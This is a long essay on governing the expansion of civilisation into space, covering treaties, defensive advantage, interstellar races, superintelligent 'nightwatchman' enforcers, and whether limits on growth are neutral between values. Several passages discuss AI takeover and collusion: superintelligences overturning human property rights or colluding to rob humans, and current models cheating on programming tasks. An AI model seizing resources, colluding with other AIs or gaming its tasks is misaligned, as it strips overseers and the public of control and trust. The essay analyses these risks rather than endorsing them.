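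Promises are also hard to make binding when one side is likely to grow stronger. Suppose two countries agree that the first has a 60% chance of winning a war, and they give it 60% of the disputed resources. Those resources make it stronger, so it may soon have a 70% chance and demand more. The second country can see this coming and may prefer to fight while its odds are still 40%. Dividing land among communities that grow at different rates creates the same fear even if nobody cheats, because the faster-growing communities will be in a better position to reopen the deal in every later generation.

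One remedy is for each party to deposit a large sum before the agreement starts, as Jon Hovi and colleagues proposed for environmental treaties. In the repeated game, a community with the original payoffs will defect if δ is 0.9 and the others take ten periods to respond. A deposit worth about 17, nearly six times what the community earns in a period by complying, is enough to deter it if it forfeits the deposit when the others catch it. The deposit also needs a holder whom both sides trust and neither can rob. Even then, a community that expects to own half of everything within ten doublings won't care much about losing its deposit.

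Rivals could also build "treaty bots" together, machines that enforce the agreement without taking further orders from either side. Assadi doubts that rivals could trust a joint project like this. In a 2015 programming contest, entrants had to write software for checking nuclear warheads during disarmament that looked legitimate but secretly approved fakes. The winner's program changed how many bytes it compared, so that an object with very little fissile material could pass as a warhead. People who think advanced AI systems will cooperate almost perfectly often expect them to prove their intentions by sharing their code. Assadi points out that if those systems resemble today's, their code may be about as hard for them to read or change as our brains are for us.

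Treaties have worked for some shared problems, as when governments agreed to phase out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. But no country wanted a thinner ozone layer for its own sake, whereas a community with a duty to grow, like Carlsmith's locust-like agent, wants the growth that a cap would forbid.

### Why defensive advantage protects only what has an owner

If holding territory takes far fewer resources than seizing it, communities can keep what they have without a ruler or a treaty. Suppose an attacker has to use ten times as many resources as the defender. If a community with 2% of all resources puts a tenth of its share into defence, an attacker would have to use 2% of all resources to conquer it. That is as much as the community owns, so the attacker would gain nothing overall.

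But an empty star has no defender. Whoever reaches it first only has to make the journey, and then has the same ten-to-one defender's advantage against everyone else, including a community that was supposed to receive the star under an earlier division. Defensive advantage therefore makes racing more attractive, because a claim nobody can overturn is worth more than one the owner might lose. Forethought lists the race for unclaimed resources among the dangers that remain even if every star system can defend itself.

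Unclaimed resources can also put claimed ones at risk. Suppose Hazel and Rowan each hold 1 unit, and 98 more have no owner. If Hazel takes all 98, it could overwhelm Rowan with about a tenth of its own resources, even if Rowan had a ten-to-one defensive advantage and spent everything it owned on defence. Initial allocation and defensive advantage work best together, because the allocation prevents anyone from growing large enough to overcome another's defences.

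Strong defences also protect communities that break rules at home. If a star system ignores a cap on copying, its neighbours can't easily get in to stop it. Strong defences therefore help enforce territorial agreements but make growth caps harder to enforce.

Nobody knows whether space favours defence. The philosopher Phil Torres has argued that colonies would drift apart in their values and technology until they fell into a war of all against all, with no central power able to keep order over such distances. *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity*, a reply to Torres, calls this picture largely flawed. Assadi notes that in tens of billions of years the expansion of the universe will cut groups of galaxies off from one another, which would give each group a perfect defence against the rest, but the race for unclaimed galaxies will be over by then.

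### Catching colonists who slip ahead

Hanson's model of colonists racing between the stars assumes nobody enforces ownership of empty oases. In March 1998 he discussed that assumption on a mailing list with the computer engineer Wei Dai, who thought perfect property rights would make things fairly simple. Colonists would divide space before leaving their home planet, and each could then settle its share at its own pace.

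Hanson (1998) replied in *Re: Burning the Cosmic Commons* that the difficulty was enforcement. Colonists racing without property rights already travel at the highest speed they can sustain, so property rights could only slow them down. Anyone who ignored the rules could then get ahead of the colonists who obeyed them. Hanson called these violators "sooners", after the settlers who entered Oklahoma before the 1889 land run officially began. He estimated that the resources needed to catch them rise roughly exponentially with the size of their lead.

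His own model suggests why. At the highest sustainable speed, each colony sends out just enough seeds for one to survive. To go faster, pursuers must launch earlier, with fewer resources. If each of their colonies can launch only half the seeds it needs, on average half of the pursuing lines die out at every stop. To have one line left after ten stops, the pursuers would need to start with about 1,000 colonies. For twenty stops, they would need about a million.

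Dai suggested that enforcers could treat all the descendants of violators as outlaws and attack them wherever they turned up. Hanson answered that enforcers would have to treat every probe as suspect unless it could prove that its ancestors came from lawful oases. Violators who stayed ahead of the wave might not care, because they would never meet anybody who wanted to punish them. The Oklahoma sooners were easier to deal with because they had to register their claims with the government they had cheated, and courts could cancel those claims.

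Dai also proposed that colonists with a common ancestor might hold large regions of the frontier and respect one another's claims, so violations would happen only where two such regions met. Hanson agreed that this might help within a region but thought its colonists would still fear falling behind their neighbours. Dai (1998) then asked whether that pressure would apply only at the borders and leave the interiors almost untouched, which might explain why astronomers have seen no colonisation wave. Hanson doubted that the interiors would stay untouched for long, but said somebody would need to model it to find out.

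Neither of them built that model in the exchange, so it remains an argument about plausible mechanisms. Hanson's position is stronger if journeys are short and numerous, since exponential resource use builds up over many stops. *Space races*, a report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, contrasts his model with one in which probes travel very long distances and there are only a few generations of them. If settlement works that way, competition between colonists has less time to change their behaviour, and the rules that apply at the first launch matter much more.

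### Why punishment across galaxies comes too late

Between galaxies, the response time in the compliance condition is millions of years. Andromeda, the nearest large galaxy, is about 2.5 million light-years away. If somebody there seizes a neighbour's territory, the news takes 2.5 million years to reach the Milky Way, and an expedition needs at least as long to get there. With the original payoffs, the threat of punishment after five million years deters only a community that discounts the future by less than about one part in seven million per year. Even a community that doubled only once in 500,000 years would have doubled ten times by then.

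Forethought gives the example of a deal between Earl on Earth and Andy in Andromeda, in which each uses some of his resources for the other's purposes. If Andy cheats, Earl will keep honouring the deal for two million years before he can find out. Distant galaxies may also leave it to others to punish an aggressor and spend their resources on their own defences.

### A nightwatchman on every probe

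Forethought concludes that enforcement has to be present in every star system and stop violations before they happen. Its essay of August 2026 develops an idea that the AI 2040 supplement on space governance mentions in passing. Every probe would carry a "nightwatchman", a superintelligent AI that enforces a short universal code. The name comes from "nightwatchman state", another term for Nozick's minimal state. The code would forbid taking other people's property, endangering the universe and creating suffering on an astronomical scale. The scheme would work as follows:

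1. People agree on the code and the design before any dangerous probe leaves the solar system. This could mean a long delay, both for reflection and so that engineers know which technologies the nightwatchmen must guard against.
2. Each probe carries a nightwatchman, which keeps a decisive advantage over the colony that the probe founds. To do this, it may have to monitor heavy industry and make sure that any new superintelligence either shares its aims or can't interfere with it.
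3. No probe may leave the colony without a copy of the nightwatchman. The nightwatchman also stops departures that break rules against wasteful racing.
4. Inside the colony, the nightwatchman prevents whatever the code prohibits, which probably requires it to audit how people use computing power. The inhabitants otherwise govern themselves.
5. People in different star systems can ask their nightwatchmen to enforce contracts between them. Earl could then trust Andy without waiting two million years. The nightwatchmen might also collect taxes for shared projects.
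6. Legitimate authorities can update the code, for example after a vote or when scientists discover a new danger, although the most distant colonies will eventually be out of reach of any message.

Slow probes and probes that can't copy themselves would not need a nightwatchman. One would be needed from the first probe that could win a race or trigger a disaster that spread between stars, and nobody yet knows how capable such a probe would have to be. Sending nightwatchmen after the probes would be risky, because rogue colonies might outrun or overpower a nightwatchman that arrived late.

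In the repeated game, a nightwatchman lowers both T and k. Defectors gain almost nothing because it is on the spot and stops them at once. It would enforce an initial allocation and keep colonies within their borders, but it would not by itself cap anyone's population. The code could include a cap if people agreed on one.

Forethought wants the expected number of nightwatchman failures across all colonies and the whole future to be far below one. If a billion galaxies each have a million settled systems, each nightwatchman's chance of ever failing must be much less than one in 10^15. Forethought hopes that backups, error correction and mathematically verified software could achieve this reliability, but concedes that nobody can do so today.

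Most of that demand comes from disasters such as vacuum decay, a hypothetical collapse in the state of empty space that would spread at the speed of light and destroy everything in its path. The essay cites Damon Binder's estimate of about a 25% chance that an advanced civilisation could trigger it on purpose. Limits on growth can tolerate more failures, because if every neighbouring star has an owner and a working nightwatchman, a single rogue system has few places to expand. A failure at the frontier would be much worse, since the galaxies ahead are empty.

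Forethought admits several drawbacks:

- The scheme is a lock-in, an arrangement that later generations may be unable to change. A code that is broad and hard to amend could block moral progress, while one that is narrow or easy to amend would give rogue colonies ways around it.
- Identical nightwatchmen could share a bug. Suppose any design has a 1% chance of a hidden flaw. If every colony uses the same design, there is a 1% chance that all of them are vulnerable. With ten independent designs, the chance that at least one has a flaw is almost 10%. Variety is safer if the damage stays local, but if one rogue colony can destroy everything, it is about ten times as dangerous.
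- Surveillance would have to be fairly extensive, perhaps covering every large industrial facility, and some people would find their future less worth having because of it.

Forethought suggests that nightwatchmen could strictly enforce rules about vacuum decay and be more lenient about taxes. They could also switch themselves off once galaxies had drifted too far apart to affect one another, though no nightwatchman would then remain to prevent astronomical suffering. The decisive question for Forethought is whether engineers can guarantee that a nightwatchman would enforce only the narrow code. If they can't, Forethought would probably oppose the idea. A machine with a loosely defined job and an unbeatable advantage over every colony would be a singleton in Bostrom's sense, with all the same dangers.

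A commenter on Forethought's essay suggests testing the arrangements before anybody leaves the solar system. People's resources would grow tenfold at a time, with a pause after each step to see what had gone wrong. This is sensible because help would be hours away when mistakes were found, but it requires everyone on Earth to wait.

### The powers that Tordesillas left out

An agreement binds only those who join it. In the Treaty of Tordesillas, Spain and Portugal drew a line 370 leagues west of the Cape Verde Islands, with new lands to the east going to Portugal and those to the west to Spain. The treaty worked fairly well between the two neighbours, who could retaliate against each other in Europe. When they disagreed about the Moluccas, the spice islands on the other side of the world, Portugal paid Spain 350,000 ducats in 1529 to give up its claim. But nobody could measure longitude accurately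 at sea, and Portuguese settlers in Brazil moved far beyond the line. In 1750 the two crowns agreed on borders that mostly followed actual occupation.

Other countries had no reason to respect the line. Henry VII of England sent John Cabot across the Atlantic in 1497, three years after the treaty. Francis I of France is said to have asked to see the clause in Adam's will that excluded him from a share of the world. In 1533 he persuaded the pope to interpret earlier papal grants as covering only lands that Spain and Portugal had already discovered, and Jacques Cartier sailed for Canada the following year. The Dutch later conquered part of Brazil and many Portuguese posts in Asia. The people who already lived in the divided lands had no say in the division.

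Excluded parties behave like the fast-growing community for which P is higher than R. They gain nothing from the agreement, so they lose nothing if it collapses. The signatories can offer them a share or, if strong enough, keep them out everywhere, but Spain and Portugal did neither. AI 2040 proposes giving every person a claim to space, which would at least remove exclusion as a grievance for everyone on Earth.

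### Launching before any agreement binds

Until an agreement takes effect, a country that launches probes breaks no rule. MacAskill warns in an essay for Forethought that seizing unowned resources within the solar system could let one country or company turn a temporary technological lead into permanent superiority. Announcing restrictions in advance would only prompt countries to launch sooner, so negotiators need to set a base date here too and void any claim made after it.

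The threat of punishment deters people who stay at home, because their government or its rivals can confiscate what they own on Earth. But someone who cares only that their descendants, or copies of their values, fill distant galaxies won't mind losing anything at home once their probe has left.

A faster probe could in principle beat the offender to its destination. Suppose a rogue probe leaves at 99% of the speed of light and a lawful one follows a year later at 99.9%. The lawful probe passes it after about 110 years. Even if the rogue probe had a 10,000-year head start, the lawful one would catch up after 1.1 million years, well before either reached Andromeda. But the rogue probe would still arrive first at every star along the early part of the route, and if it flew at the highest speed that any probe can survive, nobody could overtake it. Preventing the launch would take far fewer resources,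 but it is possible only while everyone capable of launching is within reach of the others.

### Expanding aliens

Humanity might also meet alien civilisations that it could not have consulted before adopting a limit. In 2021, Hanson and three co-authors published a model of "grabby aliens", civilisations that expand quickly, visibly change the space they occupy and prevent new civilisations from arising there. Humanity seems to have appeared surprisingly early in the universe's history, but this is less surprising if grabby civilisations will soon fill the universe, because species like ours could then arise only before that happens. Hanson and his co-authors estimated that such civilisations already control 40% to 50% of the universe's volume and that our descendants could meet them in about 200 million to 2 billion years.

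These numbers rest on very little data. Humanity is the only known example of an advanced species, and the model assumes that evolution had to pass several unlikely steps to produce it. But if aliens are expanding too, humanity could lose territory to them by holding back. If two civilisations expand towards each other at nearly the speed of light, a 10,000-year pause by one of them moves their eventual border by about 5,000 light-years, a twentieth of the width of the Milky Way. A lasting speed limit loses far more. If the aliens travel at 90% of the speed of light and humanity allows itself half that speed, humanity gets a third of the distance between them instead of half.

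Pausing to agree on rules would therefore sacrifice little even in a universe with grabby aliens, but rules that permanently slowed expansion would cede territory to civilisations without such rules. Assadi credits Lukas Finnveden with the point that the problem of competition returns whenever civilisations from different planets meet. A singleton that had ended selection for expansionism among humans would then be one slow-growing community among many, and its best hope would be that defence is easier than attack.

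### Whether property rights would survive superintelligence

These arrangements all assume that the most powerful party will respect a division that others made. In *on owning galaxies*, Simon Lermen argues that this assumption is unlikely to hold once superintelligent AI exists. He says property rights always depend on the power of the owner or the state, and a superintelligence would overturn the existing balance of power. The Aztecs, for example, were rich but militarily weaker than the Spanish, who took their gold.

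Lermen sees no reason for an AI that doesn't share human aims to hand the universe to people who might replace it. It could also leave the law formally intact and get people to sign everything away. Several such AIs might respect one another's property, but their arrangements would no more include humans than human contracts include dogs that mark trees. Even an AI that cared about humanity would have little reason to preserve whatever distribution of wealth happened to exist when it appeared.

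Replying in the comments, Scott Alexander agrees that nobody gets anything if AI is misaligned, meaning that it pursues aims its makers didn't intend. He accepts that an AI devoted to the moral good might redistribute everything, but he thinks this is very hard to build and that AI companies aren't trying to build it. He sees a strong possibility of a third outcome, in which AI follows a published specification of how it should behave, as companies try to make it do today. The specification would tell the AI to serve its users and obey the law. A chief executive who wanted to make the AI personally loyal would have to get the change past the company's safety staff, its shareholders and the government. Policymakers would then ask obedient superintelligences how to get through the transition safely, and the existing economy, including money, could carry on because the people in charge benefit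 from it and nobody has time to replace it.

Other commenters objected that current models sometimes cheat on programming tasks, which suggests that they have not fully absorbed their specifications. Alexander answered that he wasn't claiming they had, only that if humanity survives, it may be because this approach eventually succeeded. Another commenter asked whether a whole company, rather than its chief executive, could align an AI with its own interests at everyone else's expense. That objection is harder to answer, because most of the obstacles Alexander lists are people inside the company. Lermen added that current specifications describe how a chatbot should treat its users and contain very little about what a far more powerful system should do.

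Guive Assadi gives a different reason for hope. *The case for AI property rights* proposes letting AIs own property, so that they have something to lose if the legal system collapses. He argues that an AI that helped rob humans would make robbery normal and might be the next victim. He defends the idea at length in a podcast interview, AXRP's episode 48 (2026). His argument has the same structure as the compliance condition, where T is what the AI could steal, R is what it earns within the law, and P is life in a world where nobody's property is safe.

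The argument is strongest while there are many AIs of similar power, each worried about newer and better ones. It fails if Lermen is right that AIs could keep a separate system among themselves, because they could then rob humans at no loss to themselves. It also doesn't apply to a single AI that no successor will ever threaten, for which P is hardly worse than R. Even with secure property, an AI that saves more than humans do would end up with most of the land, as Hazel did.

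## Whether limits on growth are neutral between values

A free-association framework is meant to let people who disagree about how to live follow their own beliefs under a few shared rules. Limits on growth put that aim in doubt, because if they stop a community from doing what it believes it must do, its members can complain that the rules favour their neighbours.

### The complaint

A member of the archipelago's tenth community, which believes it has a duty to raise large families and found new settlements, could argue as follows:

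1. Some ways of life treat expansion or large families as a duty.
2. A limit on growth forbids people to carry out that duty.
3. The same limit costs people with other beliefs very little.
4. A rule that forbids the duties of one way of life and leaves the others alone takes a side between them.
5. A free-association framework should not take sides between ways of life.
6. So it should not limit growth.

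Premise 4 is ambiguous, because a rule can favour one way of life through its effects or through the reasons for it. A ban on theft is much harder on a sect that regards raiding as sacred than on Quakers, but people can support the ban without thinking that Quakers live better. Rawls thought no state could give every way of life an equal chance of thriving, and that a fair state should avoid laws whose purpose is to favour one of them. By that standard, a limit on growth is neutral if someone could support it without believing that small families are better than large ones.

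Believers may still feel burdened by other people's rules. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Multiculturalism* (2010) describes Peter Jones's distinction between two kinds of religious burden. Fasting is an intrinsic burden because the faith demands it. A school headscarf ban places an extrinsic burden on a girl whose faith tells her to cover her hair, because the state makes her choose between doing so and her education. Liberal defenders of multiculturalism expect believers to bear intrinsic burdens alone but want the rest of society to help with extrinsic ones. A ban on a fourth child is an extrinsic burden for a couple whose faith commands them to have one.

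### A faith that commands children

Premise 2 is true of some limits and false of others. A cap of two children per couple, for example, could conflict with the biblical command to be fruitful and multiply. The Mishnah, a collection of Jewish law from around 200 CE, records a dispute over how many children fulfil this command. The school of Shammai required two sons, while the school of Hillel, whose view prevailed, required a son and a daughter. Under the cap, about half of couples would have one of each, and the rest would have to exceed the cap or leave the duty unfulfilled. Couples who continued until they had both would have three children on average, and later rabbis encouraged people to continue beyond the minimum.

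Dividing land doesn't stop anyone from having many children, but it leaves those children with less land. Part of that burden is intrinsic, since any couple with ten children has to divide what they own by ten. The rest is extrinsic, because a community that could have claimed more land under first possession now has less to divide.

Unlike a duty to have children, a duty to settle new land can conflict with an equal division of territory. Once the tenth community has filled its share, it may not found another settlement unless a neighbour sells it land. If neighbours may not sell, the community cannot carry out its duty. The complaint that limits are not neutral is therefore strongest when a birth cap or territorial limit restricts what the duty requires.

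### A total utilitarian

Total utilitarians judge an outcome by adding up the welfare of everyone in it, so they think an extra happy life makes the world better even if it benefits nobody else. Suppose ten communities hold equal shares of land. Each share can support 1,000 people with a welfare of 10 each, or 10,000 people with a welfare of 2 each. Nine communities prefer the smaller population, which gives each a total welfare of 10,000. The tenth is utilitarian and chooses the larger population, which gives it a total welfare of 20,000.

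The ten shares produce 110,000 in total. If the utilitarians held all the land, it would produce 200,000, so by their standard the division wastes 45% of the possible output. But they could get all the land only by winning a race. If the race used up half the resources, they would end up with 100,000 and would have done better to accept the division.

Utilitarians also have options that believers lack. A couple whose faith commands them to have children can't fulfil that duty by paying for someone else's children, but a utilitarian doesn't care whose children they are and could pay the neighbours to house more people. A delay also matters little to utilitarians if it makes the future safer. In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), Bostrom calculated that, on a total utilitarian view, lowering the risk of a permanent catastrophe by one percentage point is worth postponing the settlement of space by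 more than ten million years.

No enforceable limit on growth prevents total utilitarians from doing their duty, because their duty is to do the most good they can under the circumstances, which include the limit. They can still object that a limit makes the world worse, but that is a claim about which outcomes are best, and people who reject total utilitarianism have no reason to accept it.

### Open competition favours some values too

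Removing the limits wouldn't make the framework neutral, because it would then favour whatever beliefs make communities grow fastest or, as in Hanson's race between the stars, move fastest.

Open competition hasn't wiped out other beliefs so far. Many customs that bring no obvious advantage are widespread, and some religions and constitutions have lasted for centuries. Assadi gives two reasons not to rely on this continuing. First, people today earn far more than they need to survive, so they can spend on things that don't help them compete, but incomes can't keep rising forever on fixed resources. Second, technology has changed so quickly that no set of practices has had time to win before the conditions changed. If progress eventually slows, selection will have much longer to work.

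A further defense of competition, that nobody chooses its winners whereas someone has to decide on a limit, is unconvincing in the case of land. When two communities want the same valley, some rule has to settle who gets it, and a state that follows first possession sends its police to protect whoever arrived first. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a parallel argument about culture. A state can do without an official church, but it has to run its schools in some language, and whichever it picks gives native speakers an advantage.

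The defender has a stronger case on births. A government must act to prevent a fourth child but not to allow one, so it can do without a rule about family size, although it can't avoid deciding who may vote or who receives public money, and those rules can reward or ignore growth. The lack of a neutral baseline is a good reason to choose rules about land, votes and benefits on their merits, but it doesn't show that anyone needs to cap births.

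### Choosing rules without knowing one's values

Rawls asked which principles people would choose behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing their own place in society or their beliefs about how to live. In *Human Rights and Ethnocultural Justice* (1998), Kymlicka suggests applying the same test to relations between cultural groups, by asking what people would agree to if they didn't know whether they would be born into a majority or a minority.

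Suppose ten communities share 100 units of land. In an open race, one ends up with 91 and the other nine with 1 each, while an equal division gives them 10 each. For someone equally likely to belong to any of the ten, her community would average 10 units either way, but the race gives her a nine-in-ten chance of belonging to one with only 1. If she is at all averse to risk, she should choose the division, even if the race itself uses up no resources. She can do so without believing that slow growth is better than fast growth, which makes this the most neutral justification for equal shares.

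The result depends on who is behind the veil, though. Suppose the person choosing might be anyone alive after four generations, when the tenth community has 64% of the people. Under equal shares per community, she has a 64% chance of holding a sixteenth of an original plot and a 36% chance of holding a whole one. Dividing the same land equally among everyone would give her 0.4 of a plot for certain. The average is the same under both rules, so a cautious person would now choose equal shares per head, which reward growth. Cautious people would choose equal shares per community only if they represented communities or were the people alive on the base date.

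Some believers would also reject the test itself. Someone who thinks God has told her to settle the earth won't agree to set that belief aside as if it were a mere preference. Thomas Nagel raised a related objection to Rawls in 1973. People behind the veil try to secure goods such as wealth and liberty, which are supposed to be useful whatever they turn out to believe, but Nagel argued that these goods are far more useful for some ways of life than for others.

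Religious toleration is the precedent in favour of the test. Many faiths gave up the power to impose themselves on others in return for protection from having other faiths imposed on them. A community that expects to win gains nothing from such an exchange, and the veil stops it from acting on that expectation.

A birth cap is much harder to justify this way. If each community already has its own land, and votes and public money don't depend on population size, a neighbour gains very little from a cap, while someone who believes in a duty to have children would lose a great deal. A person who didn't know which of these people she was would have good reason to leave births uncapped.

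### What a community takes from others

Another defence of land limits is that they restrict what a community takes, not what it believes. Its members can still preach, win converts and raise children. Religious freedom usually has similar limits, so even if a faith requires its followers to build a temple, they can't build it in somebody else's field.

This argument is strong if the land belongs to someone. But a community that settles an empty star nobody owns can say it has taken nothing from anyone. Defenders of limits have to reply that people have equal claims to land none of them made, so whoever takes more than an equal share takes some of what others could have had. Defenders of first possession reject this moral principle, but their own view, that arriving first creates a right to exclude everybody else, is also a moral principle.

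Distinguishing belief from action can also overlook what matters to believers. Canada's Supreme Court relied on this distinction when it upheld Alberta's limits on Hutterite land, although holding land in common was part of the Hutterites' faith. Freedom to believe in expansion is worth very little by itself to a community with a duty to expand. Limits on growth are defensible because of the neighbours' claims to the land, but those claims don't make the community's loss any smaller.

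The same principle protects the growing community when applied to births. If its members live on their own land and gain no extra votes or public money, another child takes nothing from their neighbours. But some children may move to a neighbouring territory, a very large population might threaten its neighbours' security, and a community might create digital minds that lead miserable lives. Governments can handle these exceptions with residence rules, weapons inspections and minimum standards for new minds, without capping everyone's growth.

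### Kymlicka's external protections

Kymlicka defends some land limits without claiming that they are neutral. He is concerned with national minorities, groups that had their own institutions and territory before a larger state absorbed them. Governments have often encouraged outsiders to settle in these homelands until they outnumbered the original inhabitants. Canada's first prime minister, John A. Macdonald, wanted to keep the Métis down until they were "swamped by the influx of settlers".

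A government can settle enough newcomers in a minority's homeland to outvote the minority without violating anybody's individual rights. Members of the minority can still vote, even if they lose every election. The right to move freely within a country also helps the settlers, and ethnic Russians who moved to the Baltic republics under Soviet rule defended their settlement by appealing to it. Kymlicka thinks minorities therefore need further protection, such as reserved land, long residency requirements before newcomers may vote, and public schools that teach only in the local language. Åland has rules of this kind.

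He also thinks most critics of these measures are inconsistent. Western democracies restrict immigration because they don't want settlers from another culture to outnumber them, and they usually expect the immigrants they admit to learn the majority's language. Someone who favours open borders can consistently object when minorities do the same, but most critics don't favour open borders. This reply works well against a majority that wants free movement only inside its own borders, but it works less well against a community that wants free movement everywhere, including into its own territory.

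His wider theory, in *Multicultural Citizenship* (1995), separates external protections from internal restrictions. Knight, in *Liberal Multiculturalism Reconsidered*, explains that external protections shield a group from outside pressure, while internal restrictions let a group limit the choices of its own members. Kymlicka generally supports the protections and rejects the restrictions. The argument runs roughly as follows:

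1. To be free, people need a range of options and the ability to reconsider their choices.
2. A culture provides the options and gives them meaning.
3. Changing cultures is difficult, so people need access to their own.
4. Members of a minority can lose that access when a larger group outnumbers or outbids them, while members of the majority face no such danger.
5. Nobody chooses which culture to be born into, and justice requires correcting disadvantages that people didn't choose.
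6. So the minority may have protections that others don't need.

The argument openly rests on a value, equality between cultural groups, although Kymlicka cares about groups for the sake of the individuals in them. Members of a missionary faith who regard all other cultures as mistakes won't share this value. Kymlicka therefore concedes part of the complaint and replies that some value has to govern the division of land and that equality is a fair one.

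Whether Kymlicka's argument supports a particular limit depends on who needs protection. It supports Åland's land rules because Ålanders are a small minority in Finland. It doesn't support Alberta's law, since the government there restricted a small minority for the benefit of the majority. The archipelago is a harder case because the tenth community begins as a tenth of the population and ends up outnumbering everyone else. A limit imposed at the start looks like a majority holding down a minority, but if the other communities wait until they are vulnerable, they may have lost the power to impose one. Kymlicka warns that a minority that postpones its claims can become too weak even to make them.

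A cap on births fits his theory badly. If a community fined its own members for having a third child, the fine would be an internal restriction, which he generally rejects. If an outside authority imposed the fine for the neighbours' benefit, it would protect one group by intruding on the family lives of another.

### Knight's objections

Knight argues that some external protections are internal restrictions in practice. Under the Canadian policies he discusses, Aboriginal people couldn't sell reserve land to outsiders. A member who wanted to pursue a career elsewhere had to give up a home in return for a share of the band's funds worth less than the market price. An inalienable share of a star would put its owner in the same position.

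Kymlicka had defended such bans on the grounds that people might otherwise sell because they were poor or didn't understand the consequences. Knight replies that a just society would remove both problems by giving people enough money and a good education. This answers Kymlicka's worry, but it doesn't help when well-off, well-informed households each sell for a good price and together lose the territory, as Rowan's households did when they sold to Hazel.

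Kymlicka gives national minorities stronger rights than immigrants, partly because immigrants chose to leave their culture behind. Another of Knight's objections is that immigrants' grandchildren made no such choice. The same objection applies to the view that the tenth community's children should live with less land because their parents chose to have large families.

Knight even thinks liberals should sometimes encourage small cultures to merge into larger ones, because people in a large, open society have more ideas and options to choose from. The merging should be slow, perhaps taking several generations, and members of the small culture should be treated equally. If he is right, the disappearance of slow-growing communities need not be a loss. But his argument depends on the larger culture offering more freedom than the smaller one. That may often be true where minorities live in today's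 liberal democracies, but expansionist selection does not ensure it, since a community can become the largest by having many children and discouraging them from leaving.

### Reproductive freedom

A birth cap can be wrong even if it treats all values alike. In 1968, a United Nations conference in Tehran declared that parents have a basic human right to decide freely and responsibly how many children to have and how far apart. Hardin rejected this right in his case for coercion, published the same year, arguing that people in a welfare state can't be free to have as many children as they like if everyone else has to support the children.

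Part of Hardin's argument helps opponents of caps. He accepted that the public would have no interest in controlling births if each family depended only on its own resources and having too many children brought its own punishment. A fixed share of land comes close to creating this condition for a whole community. But the punishment would fall mainly on the children, and few people today would accept that as a reason to leave families alone.

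John Stuart Mill, usually a defender of liberty, wrote in *On Liberty* (1859) that having a child without a fair prospect of supporting and educating it is a wrong against the child. He thought the state could legitimately forbid couples to marry unless they could support a family. His argument would justify requiring parents to provide for each child, which many large families could do, but it wouldn't justify a fixed limit on the number of children.

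In *One Child* (2016), the philosopher Sarah Conly argues that people have an important interest in raising a family, that one child satisfies it, and that nobody has a right to more when a growing population seriously harms others. Her argument suits a planet with shared resources better than communities with separate shares. She also assumes that a second or third child has similar value for everyone, which a couple who see having more children as a religious duty would deny.

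Enforcing a limit through compulsory sterilisation or abortion violates people's control over their own bodies, whatever the reason for the limit. Fines and taxes avoid this but are easier for the rich to ignore. Limits on copying digital minds avoid it too, because making a copy involves no pregnancy. A person who wants to run a thousand copies of herself also has a weaker claim than a couple who want a child, since having a family hardly requires a thousand members. Someone who regards her copies as extensions of herself might disagree and compare the limit to a rule about how much she may think.

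### Whether preventing extra lives is a loss

Population ethics, the part of moral philosophy that compares outcomes with different numbers of people, raises another objection. If a happy life is good for the world, something valuable is lost when a cap prevents one, even though the person who would have lived it never exists to complain. Philosophers disagree about this, and three families of views give different results.

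The total view adds up everyone's welfare, as total utilitarians do. The average view divides that sum by the number of people. On a person-affecting view, an outcome can be worse only if it is worse for someone, so failing to create a happy person harms nobody. Suppose a community has 100 people with a welfare of 10 each, and a cap would prevent another 100 from being born.

| Without the cap | Total view | Average view | Person-affecting view |
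|---|---|---|---|
| 200 people, all with a welfare of 6 | Cap loses 200 | Cap raises the average from 6 to 10 | Cap saves the first 100 people from losing 4 each |
| 100 more people at 10, nobody else affected | Cap loses 1,000 | Cap changes nothing | Cap changes nothing |
| 100 more people at 2, nobody else affected | Cap loses 200 | Cap raises the average from 6 to 10 | Cap changes nothing |
| 100 more people at −2, nobody else affected | Cap prevents a loss of 200 | Cap raises the average from 4 to 10 | On most versions, cap prevents harm |

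The table leaves out what parents want. If they would be unhappy without more children, a cap harms existing people, which counts against the cap even on a person-affecting view.

The third row is awkward for the average view, which implies that lives worth living should be prevented, even if they affect nobody else, merely because they would lower an average. The total view also has a well-known difficulty, which Derek Parfit called the "repugnant conclusion" in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). It implies that a large enough population whose lives are barely worth living is better than a smaller one whose lives are excellent. Dividing land lets communities that accept this conclusion act on it in their own territory without imposing it on everyone else.

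A strict person-affecting view gives almost no grounds for supporting or opposing long-term limits on growth, because of what Parfit called the "non-identity problem". A cap changes when couples have children, and therefore which children they have, so after a few generations almost everyone alive may be someone who would never have existed without it. Those people can't say that the cap made them worse off, and most people in an uncapped world couldn't say that crowding had made them worse off, since they would not have existed under a cap.

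Even total utilitarians shouldn't automatically favour the fastest-growing community. If competition eliminated consciousness, as Bostrom fears it might, there would be no welfare left to add up. Suppose an uncapped future is worth 100 if its inhabitants stay conscious and nothing if they don't, while a capped future is certain to be worth 55. A total utilitarian should then choose the cap if the chance of losing consciousness is above 45%. These figures are invented, and nobody knows the real ones.

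On these views, the case for caps is strongest when extra people would make others' lives worse or have bad lives themselves. If the extra people would live well and make nobody else worse off, only the average view ever favours preventing their existence, and for a reason few people accept. Anyone who supports a cap in that case has to appeal to some other value, such as preserving a variety of communities, so they can hardly call the cap neutral.

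### Fixing a division forever

A permanent division of resources favours the values that exist when it takes effect. If people had divided the world's unclaimed resources among its religions in 1800, the Latter-day Saints, who founded their church in 1830 and now have more than 17 million members, would have received nothing. Dividing resources among communities fixes which ways of life own them. A division among individuals would have fixed only the initial owners, which would have been better for the Latter-day Saints because converts could have brought their own shares.

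Past settlements rarely lasted, partly because people died and their successors wanted something else. Assadi notes that advanced AI could change this, because AI systems need not age and might preserve very detailed values indefinitely. If such systems enforced a division, as nightwatchmen on probes might, mistakes made at the start could remain in force after everyone who made them had died.

In *Better Futures*, MacAskill (2025) argues that we should assume we have almost no idea what the best achievable futures look like, so committing now to one vision would be a great mistake. He would rather aim for "viatopia", a condition in which the risk of catastrophe is very low, many moral outlooks can flourish, and society can still steer towards whatever turns out to be best.

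A permanent limit is hard to reconcile with this aim, but so is having no limit. If a fast-growing community comes to hold 99% of everything, the others can't easily undo that either. Lifting a limit is usually easier than bringing back a way of life that has disappeared, so there is reason to set limits at first and review them later.

Goldstein and Salib doubt that anyone could make such arrangements permanent. They point out that a well-known argument for lock-in assumes a single institution with unchallenged military and economic power, which has never existed. They think elections, separated powers and individual rights would stop one from arising. If they are right, a division meant to be permanent is less dangerous than it sounds because it would probably fail. Including a procedure for changing the division would make its failure less disruptive.

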